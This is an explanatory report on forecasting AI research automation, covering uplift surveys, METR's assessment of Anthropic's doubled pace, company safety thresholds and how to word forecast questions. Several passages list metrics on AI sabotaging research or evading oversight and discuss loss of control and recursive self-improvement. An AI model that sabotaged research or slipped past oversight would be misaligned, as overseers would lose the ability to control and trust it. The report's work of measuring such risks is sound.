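If a model gives four successive words in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is four. On average, its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words, so a lower perplexity is better.

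Perplexity is a very early indicator, because developers can measure it while a model is still in training. It improves smoothly as training compute grows, and nobody has to write tasks or pay people to attempt them. But companies can compare figures only if they use the same text and the same units. Many models split words into pieces, and if a model splits a word in two and gives each piece a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is two per piece but four per word.

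Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limits based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results on tasks, which can make it much better at those tasks without improving its text prediction. A company could therefore stay under a perplexity limit while its AI became far more capable.

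This objection is strong against using perplexity alone as a limit, but weaker against using it as one of several indicators, where it could show that pretraining had suddenly become more effective.

### What people say about their own speed

Tests measure what AI can do, but a forecaster also wants to know how much it helps researchers. The easiest way to find out is to ask them how much more they get done with it.

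People's estimates of their uplift from AI vary widely. According to *wunan's shortform*, one of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, gave a median uplift of twofold and a mean of more than threefold among heavy users. A single high estimate can raise the mean well above the median. If eight people report a doubling and a ninth reports a twelvefold gain, the median is two and the mean is just over three. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, some staff gave estimates as high as twelvefold. METR gave these polls limited weight because people had not thought much about their answers.

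People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast but were actually working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. If the same error applied to a reported doubling, the true uplift would be about 1.3.

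That correction is probably out of date. In newer data from METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers who returned from the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI, although the result was uncertain enough to allow for no effect. The true benefit was probably larger, because many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Forecasters will most need trials like this as AI becomes more useful, but the trials will also become harder to run, because fewer people will agree to work without AI.

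Surveys can be better than the one Anthropic used in February to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR criticised the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and the lack of detail in the possible answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence.

Surveys measure a transition roughly as it happens, since people report on the tools they have now. They are most useful if a company asks the same people the same questions every few months. If everyone exaggerates by half every time, the trend will still be right even though the level is wrong.

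### How much of the work AI does

AI companies often publish the share of their code that AI writes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50% of new code at Google. Anthropic's figure for merged code was above 80% by May.

These percentages are easy to calculate but are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up work. Suppose a research team used to spend half its time on coding. If AI does 80% of the coding without supervision, the team's work takes 60% as long as before, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Raising the share to 99% makes it only about twice as fast, because the other half of the work still takes just as long. AI-written code that people would not otherwise have written also raises the share without saving them any time.

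The share of all research tasks that AI does would be more informative, but no company publishes a standard figure for it. A forecaster would have to fix the list of tasks in advance, because if researchers stop doing a task as soon as AI can do it, a survey of how they spend their time will always show them doing work that AI can't do. It would be better to take the tasks of, say, 2024, weight them by the hours people spent on them that year, and estimate what fraction of those hours AI could replace now.

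Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that would give a fuller picture. They fall into four groups:

| Source of data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; reductions in the compute needed for a given ability |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
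| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; how often AI's work has defects; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| The organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; how the company uses its chips; the share of spending that goes on compute; what AI may do without approval |

Several of these indicators could reveal automation even if a company said nothing about its models. One is the capital share, the percentage of AI research and development spending that goes to compute. A company that spends $6 billion on compute and $4 billion on people has a capital share of 60%. If it doubles its compute spending and keeps the same staff, the share rises to 75%. This could mean that AI is replacing researchers, or only that the company wants a bigger training run. If the company is also hiring fewer researchers and using more of its chips to run AI internally, automation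 becomes the more likely explanation.

About half of the metrics concern oversight rather than speed. Chan and colleagues are interested in the gap between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in its work, that gap is probably growing. Measures of speed alone would not show this growth, which is a useful warning for anyone forecasting a loss of control.

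Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with the easier measures, such as staff surveys, headcount and lists of what AI may do without approval. Outsiders can already estimate headcount and chip use from public sources.

### Revenue and the wider economy

Customers' spending is harder to fake than a test score. The revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

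Much of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it earns most of the revenue.

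AI revenue lags capability because customers need time to find uses for a new model. It also precedes further progress because it pays for more chips. Revenue could be a very misleading indicator in a fast takeoff, since a company that found its best model more valuable for its own research might not sell it at all. Revenue can also understate what AI is worth to customers, because competition can push prices far below that value.

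Statistics for the whole economy usually change even later. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what they should show if rapid progress in computing were about to sharply accelerate economic growth. The answer depends on how easily information technology can replace other things.

One test is whether people spend a rising share of their money on whatever is improving fastest. If computing halves in price and people buy 50% more of it, they spend a quarter less on it, and it becomes a smaller part of the economy. If they buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on it. Suppose productivity grows 10% a year in computing and 1% a year elsewhere. Overall productivity grows about 1.5% a year when computing is 5% of the economy, but 5.5% when it is half. Growth can therefore accelerate only if the share spent on the fastest-improving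 goods rises.

The other tests are about production. If machines can easily replace workers, owners of capital should receive a rising share of income, information technology should make up more of that capital, and productivity should grow faster and faster.

Most of Nordhaus's tests were negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. Capital's share of income had risen, but so slowly that if that trend continued, a singularity would be about a century away. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's more recent tracker has not shown decisive evidence of a takeoff either.

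These tests are good at catching a transformation that spreads gradually through the economy, but they would probably miss one that began inside a few AI companies. Some of the signs also have other causes. For example, capital's share of income can rise because large companies face less competition.

### The signs that researchers would look for

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked AI researchers what would show that automated research was close. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

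In 22 of the interviews, the researchers discussed milestones or evidence that would considerably change their minds. These were the main signs:

| Sign | Times mentioned |
|---|---|
| Better coding, including longer tasks | 8 |
| A demonstration of autonomous research, even an unreliable one | 5 |
| Rising productivity, until companies no longer need researchers | 3 |
| A measured uplift for researchers, such as tenfold | 3 |
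| Companies keeping their best models to themselves | 2 |

Some of the examples were specific enough to forecast. One professor would look for an AI that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. A nonprofit researcher suggested an AI that could train a small language model almost entirely by itself. A PhD student wanted to see AI propose a new training method and show that it worked on a model with 30 billion parameters.

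Coding isn't necessarily the best indicator, even though it came up most often. Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and executing them, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Coding tests mainly measure execution. One interviewee suggested watching whether AI gets better at judging research ideas, especially in areas it has not trained on.

The sample was small and not random, and Field alone developed the categories for sorting the answers. The counts are therefore a good source of candidate indicators but a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. The interviews took place when the best models could do software tasks of only an hour or two, so some researchers might now choose different indicators.

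Keeping models internal is an unusual indicator because it makes the others harder to see. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep research-capable AI internal, and only a fifth expected them to release it. Fewer impressive public models could therefore mean either that progress had slowed or that it had sped up inside companies.

### Triggers, and what to do when indicators disagree

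Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials rethink their plans if AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Both triggers need more detail before anyone could check them. The first has no success rate, and the second leaves unclear whether to count tasks, hours or spending.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against tying indicators to a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached scores that once seemed remarkable, but policy did not change dramatically after any of these. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. Their triggers are better understood as points at which officials have to decide whether existing plans still make sense.

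They recommend tracking several indicators, each relevant to a different disagreement. Tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems bear on whether current methods can produce general AI. The share of research that AI does bears on the speed of takeoff, and national productivity bears on how quickly AI spreads. The cost of training runs helps show whether larger models still bring better results. They also recommend that officials track abilities that matter for national security, such as hacking.

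Counting how many indicators point each way is a poor way to combine them, because several may share the same weakness. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three measures of AI progress but not in a fourth, a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2. Those three mostly covered programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. WeirdML V2 gives models no external tools, and recent training has not focused on working without them.

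A hypothetical case with made-up probabilities shows how to weigh this sort of disagreement. Suppose the time horizon and a capability index both start rising twice as fast, but AI gets no faster at improving its research judgement, as experts grade it without knowing which model did the work. A forecaster considers three explanations:

| | General acceleration | Acceleration only on checkable tasks | No real acceleration |
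|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Chance that the time horizon speeds up | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that the index then speeds up too | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Chance that judgement does not speed up | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Probability after the time horizon | 47% | 47% | 7% |
| Probability after the index as well | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| Probability after all three | 19% | 75% | 7% |

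The forecaster updates the probability of each hypothesis by multiplying it by the chance of the observation if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

The index barely changes how likely each explanation is, because it uses the same kind of tasks as the time horizon and would probably have sped up with it under either of the first two explanations. The test of judgement matters far more, because its expected result depends on which explanation is right. General acceleration ends up less likely than it was at the start, even though two of the three indicators show acceleration.

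The third indicator has to be reliable enough to detect a real speed-up, though. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, so it might have missed a real change in speed. If noise gave the test of judgement a 60% chance of showing no speed-up during a general acceleration, the final probability of general acceleration would be 41% instead of 19%. The forecaster should then pay for a better test of judgement before looking for a fourth measure of coding.

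### When an indicator becomes a target or a secret

An indicator usually becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise scores on it. This is Goodhart's law. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the level of human experts. But when researchers hid one answer option, GPT-4 correctly filled in the missing text 57% of the time, which suggests that some of the questions may have been in its training data.

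A company can also choose which version of a model to submit to a public ranking. Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversational style and that differed substantially from the version it released.

Incentives could also distort measures of automation. If investors reward a high share of AI-written code, managers can ask staff to let AI write code that nobody needs. If a high uplift would trigger a safety rule, staff may feel pressure to report a low one. A forecaster should therefore ask who benefits from a high or low figure, and trust an indicator more when it moves against the interests of whoever reports it.

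Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month and tests that outsiders keep secret. This helps keep models from being trained on the questions, but it makes the tests harder for other people to check.

Companies also keep many of the best indicators private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That danger is real, but the redactions mean that outsiders must rely on METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence. Anthropic's February case that its models could not automate research also relied substantially on unpublished evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

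Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive metrics confidentially to governments, which might publish only figures for the whole industry. An average or median could hide the fact that one company might be close to a transition. If four companies have a labour uplift of two and a fifth has an uplift of 12, the average is four and the median is two. A government should therefore also publish the highest value, even if it doesn't name the company.

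## Judging whether a threshold has been crossed

Even with good indicators, someone has to judge whether a threshold has been crossed. AI companies have to make this judgment under their own safety policies. Anthropic faced such a decision in the second half of 2026, and well-informed people who looked at much the same evidence disagreed.

### The companies' thresholds

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated research. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would at the baseline.

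OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also combine what AI can do with how fast progress is going:

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Replace all the company's researchers and engineers | High: help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Critical: be a superhuman research scientist | Replace any team at Google that works on improving AI |
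| Pace | Twice the baseline | Critical: five times the baseline, for several months | Substantially above the baseline |
| Baseline | The fastest sustained pace without much help from AI, and the pace expected without it | 2024 | Historical rates |
| AI's part | Plausibly a substantial part of the doubling | The model causes the speed-up | The use of AI causes the speed-up |
| Who decides | The company, with outside review of its risk reports | The company's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The company, through internal councils |

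Companies revise these policies often, so a forecast should name the version it uses.

Suppose AI makes a company's progress three times as fast as in 2024, its fastest year before AI helped much. The company would have passed Anthropic's pace threshold but not OpenAI's critical one. Whether it would have passed Google DeepMind's depends on what "substantially" means. In all three cases, the company itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold and would have to act on that decision.

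Anthropic's October 2024 policy used different thresholds from its current ones. The lower threshold was AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. The higher was about 1,000-fold growth in effective compute within a year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so 1,000-fold growth was roughly two years of progress in one.

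The old and new pace thresholds both require a doubling, but they can differ greatly. If effective compute would now grow twelvefold a year without AI's help, as in the earlier example, doubling that pace means 144-fold growth a year. Growth of 1,000-fold a year would require about 2.8 times the pace.

### Anthropic's case from July to November

Under the July policy, a doubling counts only if a substantial part of it plausibly comes from automated research rather than from more staff or chips. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic can reach the threshold by observing such a doubling or by expecting one.

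In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. That possibility was the main question by the time Anthropic published its next report in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction. The company's best tests had become too easy for the models.

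Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2." METR also read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." This criticism is fair, because the uncertainty is many times larger than the 0.03 gap between that figure and two.

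From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. It did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its AI.

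Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. They compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

| | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Main analysis of the AECI, Anthropic's combined test score | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
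| Other ways of analysing the AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and not everyone on METR's team agreed with it. It is also based partly on evidence which Anthropic did not let METR publish.

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold.

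By then there were at least six verdicts, and they were not all about the same thing:

| Date | Who | What they judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic, in its public report | Acceleration up to July | Less than twofold |
| 5 November | METR, in its review of that report | Models that existed on 15 July | Plausibly over the threshold |
| 5 November | METR, in its own assessment | Pace in October on well-specified tasks | About twofold |
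| 6 November | Cotra | METR's public findings | Over the threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic, in a system card | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not over it, but uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in its filing | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress | Over the threshold |

Anthropic's last two verdicts can both be true, as Zinner points out, though they seem to contradict each other. The first covers only Mythos 5.2, while the second takes account of models Anthropic expects to build later.

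Forecasters could now resolve a question posed in July about whether Anthropic would declare the threshold met by the end of the year, but not one about whether progress would double, because the filing does not give the size or date of the acceleration that Anthropic expects. METR saw some of the company's forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted those too.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, based her verdict on what had already happened. She read the policy as mainly requiring that progress be twice as fast as the best earlier sustained rate and that this be plausibly because of AI, and she thought METR's findings met both conditions. Her reading is reasonable if "about twice" is close enough to twice, but it also depends on several other choices.

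### Choosing the baseline

METR compared recent progress with the average over the previous 19 months, but Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained progress without much help from AI, which could be faster than that average. Brinsa reports that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it is.

The AECI has recently been rising by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 15 points a year. But if Anthropic's best sustained pace before AI helped much were 18 points a year, the recent pace would be only 1.6 times that.

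The policy's other baseline, the pace Anthropic would expect without AI's help, is harder to estimate because nobody can observe it. New training methods and extra staff might have raised progress to 20 points a year anyway, in which case the current pace is less than 1.5 times the baseline. But if AI was already helping a lot in 2025, METR's baseline is too high and 1.9 is too low.

A yearly average can also hide a recent change. If progress ran at 1.5 times the old pace for six months and 2.3 times for the next six, the average would be 1.9. A forecaster who used the whole year would conclude that the pace had not doubled, while one who used only the last six months would conclude that it had.

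### Choosing the models and the index

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how test difficulty is distributed. Changing those assumptions gives values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

METR gave two possible explanations for getting a lower figure, 1.4, when it included every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would presumably make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other companies do, so comparing them with those companies' models would understate Anthropic's progress.

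Unreleased models matter as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding newer internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out the explanation that there was a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and the pace was otherwise unchanged, which someone could still argue from public models alone.

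A one-time jump can easily look like acceleration. Suppose a company's score rises by 15 points a year, and in one year a much larger model adds another seven points at once. The score rises by 22 points that year, almost 1.5 times the usual amount, but the next year it rises by 15 again.

Progress could also have both jumped and lastingly accelerated. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the data fit quite well if progress was also 1.63 times as fast afterwards. Starting the faster trend ten weeks later gave a factor of 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached about twice the old pace.

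These graphs are informal, and dprkay chose the lines after seeing the data, so a good fit is weaker evidence. But they show that a reader can accept every score METR published and still doubt that progress had doubled over the whole year.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR estimated that AI was responsible for a majority of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but considered this substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The only cause METR confidently ruled out was faster growth in training compute.

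Whether AI's 80% share of the extra progress is enough depends on the rule. If the causes simply add up, a pace of 1.9 means 0.9 of extra progress, of which AI supplied 0.72. With AI's help alone, progress would have been about 1.7 times as fast. If a rule required AI to double the pace by itself, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25, assuming AI's share stayed at 80%. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI plausibly supplied a substantial part of the doubling, so 80% is more than enough.

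nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began that year, later added a serious objection to METR's explanation. OpenAI's scores on the public Epoch Capabilities Index started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents, which were not good enough yet. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, and then they also started rising about twice as fast. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time gain from training models to reason, only later.

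METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic thought the same about its speed-up that year but believed AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what has kept progress fast since then, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at a roughly constant rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is the main cause, that rate should increase further, and OpenAI's rate should increase again too. But a constant rate would not rule out AI as the main cause, since AI might have to help more and more just to offset diminishing returns.

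The objection also affects the baseline. If reasoning training would have sped Anthropic up by 40% anyway, Anthropic would have to reach 2.8 times its old pace to double the pace it would have had without AI. That is well above METR's central estimate.

### How much evidence is enough

In its review, METR considered it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Both views can hold, because a claim with a 35% chance of being true is plausible but probably false. Policy writers therefore have to specify whether a threshold counts as crossed when crossing is plausible or only when it is probable.

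Three possible rules give very different dates. Suppose that as METR's central estimate rises, its interval still runs from 0.79 to 1.47 times that estimate.

- A cautious company acts as soon as the interval fails to rule out a doubling. This happens when the central estimate reaches about 1.4.
- A company that acts when a doubling is more likely than not waits until the estimate reaches about 2.
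- A company that wants strong proof waits until the whole interval is above 2, which happens when the estimate reaches about 2.5.

If the estimate rises by 0.1 a month, the most cautious company acts almost a year before the one that wants strong proof. At METR's estimate of 1.9, only the most cautious company would already have acted.

The right rule depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If *F* is the cost of acting when the threshold has not been crossed, and *M* is the cost of failing to act when it has, a company should act when the probability of a crossing is above

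$$\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If failing to act would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability that the threshold has been crossed reaches 10%. METR's interval implies very roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above two, so even doubtful evidence would justify action.

This argument works best for precautions that are fairly easy to take. When Anthropic reaches its threshold, it plans to record all critical AI development activity, use AI to look for security threats from staff and AI systems, and test more systematically whether its models are aligned. The policy separately recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. It would be reasonable to want stronger evidence, though not proof, before taking on those greater burdens.

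A very low standard is also a problem, because people will stop paying attention if a company announces with every model release that it may have crossed a threshold.

Acting on expectations helps with a different problem, which is that the evidence arrives late. By the time test scores show an acceleration, the research behind it has already happened. But outsiders can check an expectation even less easily than a measurement, and a company selling shares might like investors to think that its research is speeding up. (It also has legal reasons to warn them about risks, so the announcement is not strong evidence of exaggeration.)

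Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report, which would let someone outside both organisations examine the evidence.

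### Routine help or recursive self-improvement

We cannot tell from a doubled pace whether AI is improving itself. At a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), experts disagreed about where automated AI research was heading. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers see the use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

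In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, asks where ordinary AI development ends and recursive self-improvement begins, and which ways of setting up an AI system need stricter safeguards. The set-up matters because companies can use the same model in very different ways. A company might let it fix bugs in experiments that people designed, or let thousands of copies choose the experiments and train the next model.

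A forecaster can tell these cases apart with a few questions about a particular improvement:

- Did a person or an AI choose what to try?
- Who decided whether it had worked?
- Would the research have continued for a month if people had stopped taking part?
- Is the resulting model better at finding the next improvement?

Suppose a researcher devises a new training method, AI writes the code in an hour instead of two days, and the researcher checks the results. This is routine assistance, even if it makes the whole company twice as fast. If AI devises the method, tests it and uses it to train a successor that finds the next method sooner, this is recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's strict sense. Many real cases will fall in between, such as AI running every experiment while people decide once a week which direction to pursue.

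Brinsa reports that METR mainly found AI helping people do research, with early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. Anthropic could therefore have crossed its pace threshold while most of the AI's work there still counted as routine assistance under these tests. The danger does not depend entirely on the label, though, because people would have half as much time to respond to each advance either way.

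### Rules for reaching a verdict

Settling a few things before the data came in could have prevented, or at least narrowed, most of the arguments about Anthropic's threshold.

1. Write the baseline as a number with dates, such as "15 points a year, the average from March 2024 to October 2025." If the policy uses the best earlier period, say how long a period has to be.
2. Name the index, the models to include and the method of analysis. If several methods are equally good, agree to take the median of their results.
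3. Ask about pace and cause separately, as with a catastrophe.
4. Say whether the verdict is about a model or a company, on what date, and whether expectations count.
5. Choose the standard of proof according to what will follow from the verdict. A company can use a low standard for taking precautions, while a forecasting contest uses "more likely than not" to score its questions.
6. Let someone who has access to the evidence but no stake in the answer give a probability as well as a verdict.
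7. Set a date to look again. Anthropic's admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration until afterwards suggests that some first verdicts will be wrong.

Collecting evidence from different stages of the work also helps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts its measures into inputs (such as how much its staff use AI agents), process (such as how researchers see their use of AI), and outputs (such as the number of experiments and the company's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index). If use of AI doubles but the scores rise no faster than before, the company is relying on AI more but has not shown that it is progressing faster.

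Here is how some differently worded questions would have come out in mid-November 2026:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Has Anthropic declared that it has met its threshold? | Yes |
| Is METR's main AECI estimate at least twice the earlier pace? | No, it is 1.9 |
| Does METR's interval rule out a doubling? | No |
| Has AI doubled the pace without help from other causes? | Probably not, since the central estimates imply about 1.7 |
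| Would progress keep accelerating with staff and chips fixed? | Unknown |

A forecaster who had asked only whether Anthropic would "cross the threshold" could defend either answer. When a question turns out to be this ambiguous, it is usually fairest to score it as unresolved and publish the evidence for both answers, rather than choose an interpretation after everyone knows which forecasters it would favour.

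## Forecasting the dates and revising them

People could still disagree in 2030 about whether the forecast "AI research will be automated by 2028" came true, because both the deadline and the milestone are ambiguous. "By 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. Research could count as automated once AI writes all the code, or only once a company could do without its researchers.

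### Writing a question with a definite answer

AI companies' predictions can be vague. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to restate this prediction precisely enough to be proved true or false, and argues that Anthropic should have made intermediate predictions too. Without them, it is hard to tell that a forecast is going wrong until shortly before its final date.

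To make the claim about automated research checkable, a forecaster has to fill in nine things:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind |
| Measure | Share of the company's research work that AI can do without human help |
| Threshold | 95% |
| Baseline | The tasks its researchers and engineers did in 2026, weighted by the hours they took |
| Deadline | 31 December 2028 |
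| Source | A published assessment by outsiders with access to the company |
| Adjudicator | Three judges, named in advance, who decide by majority |
| Fallback | If no assessment appears by 30 June 2029, the judges use whatever evidence is public |
| Condition | No company or government deliberately halts the training of leading models for more than three months |

No company publishes a figure like this yet, so the fallback could easily end up deciding the question. A forecaster who dislikes that could ask instead whether a company will announce that it has automated its research. That question would be much easier to settle, but the answer would partly depend on what companies choose to announce.

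Small questions need a simpler forecasting setup. A writer at Epoch AI gave AI a 10% chance of being able to move an article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch AI's website by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. The AI passes if the writer would want to use the result in practice. This test is subjective, but everyone knows who will judge the result and what they will look at.

The condition is the hardest part to get right. Suppose a forecaster gives automated research a 50% chance of arriving by the deadline if nobody slows down and 10% if somebody does, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall chance is then only 38%.

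Cancelling the question after a slowdown also makes it harder to score. Suppose AI would reach the threshold in 50 of 100 possible futures if nobody slowed down. In half of those 50, companies see it coming and slow down, so the judges cancel the question. AI then reaches the threshold in 25 of the remaining 75 futures, or 33%, which makes the forecaster's correct 50% look too high. The unconditional version is therefore worth forecasting too, since nobody has to cancel it.

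### Dating the first milestone, then the gaps

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project turned milestone definitions into dates in two steps. It forecast when the first milestone, the superhuman coder, would arrive, and then how long each later milestone would take to follow.

For the second step, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a superhuman coder in March 2027, the date in the *AI 2027* scenario. They estimated how long people would need to cross each gap with no help from AI and no extra computing power, and then how much AI would speed them up. The gap between the superhuman coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) went like this:

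1. There was a 15% chance of no gap, because the first superhuman coder might already be good enough at the rest of research.
2. There was a 25% chance that the AI would only need new training environments, which might take people two years to build. There was a 30% chance that this training would also need much more computing power, and a 30% chance that the gap would be a scientific problem. Either of these might take about five years. Leaving out the 15%, the overall median was four years.
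3. A superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress five times as fast. Coding itself might go 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.
4. A SAR would make it 25 times as fast. This estimate came mostly from surveys of AI researchers.

The speed-up grows as the AI gets better, so each year of human work takes less time than the one before. If it grows by a steady percentage, the four years go roughly like this:

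| Year of human work | Average speed-up | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 60 days |
| Second | 9 | 40 days |
| Third | 14 | 27 days |
| Fourth | 20 | 18 days |

That makes 145 days, or 0.4 years. Allowing for the 15% chance of no gap lowers the median to about 0.3 years, the figure Kokotajlo and Lifland published. This puts the SAR in July 2027. If the speed-up had stayed fivefold, the four years would have taken almost ten months. Four forecasters from FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55 years for the same gap and a 10% chance that it would exceed 2.1 years.

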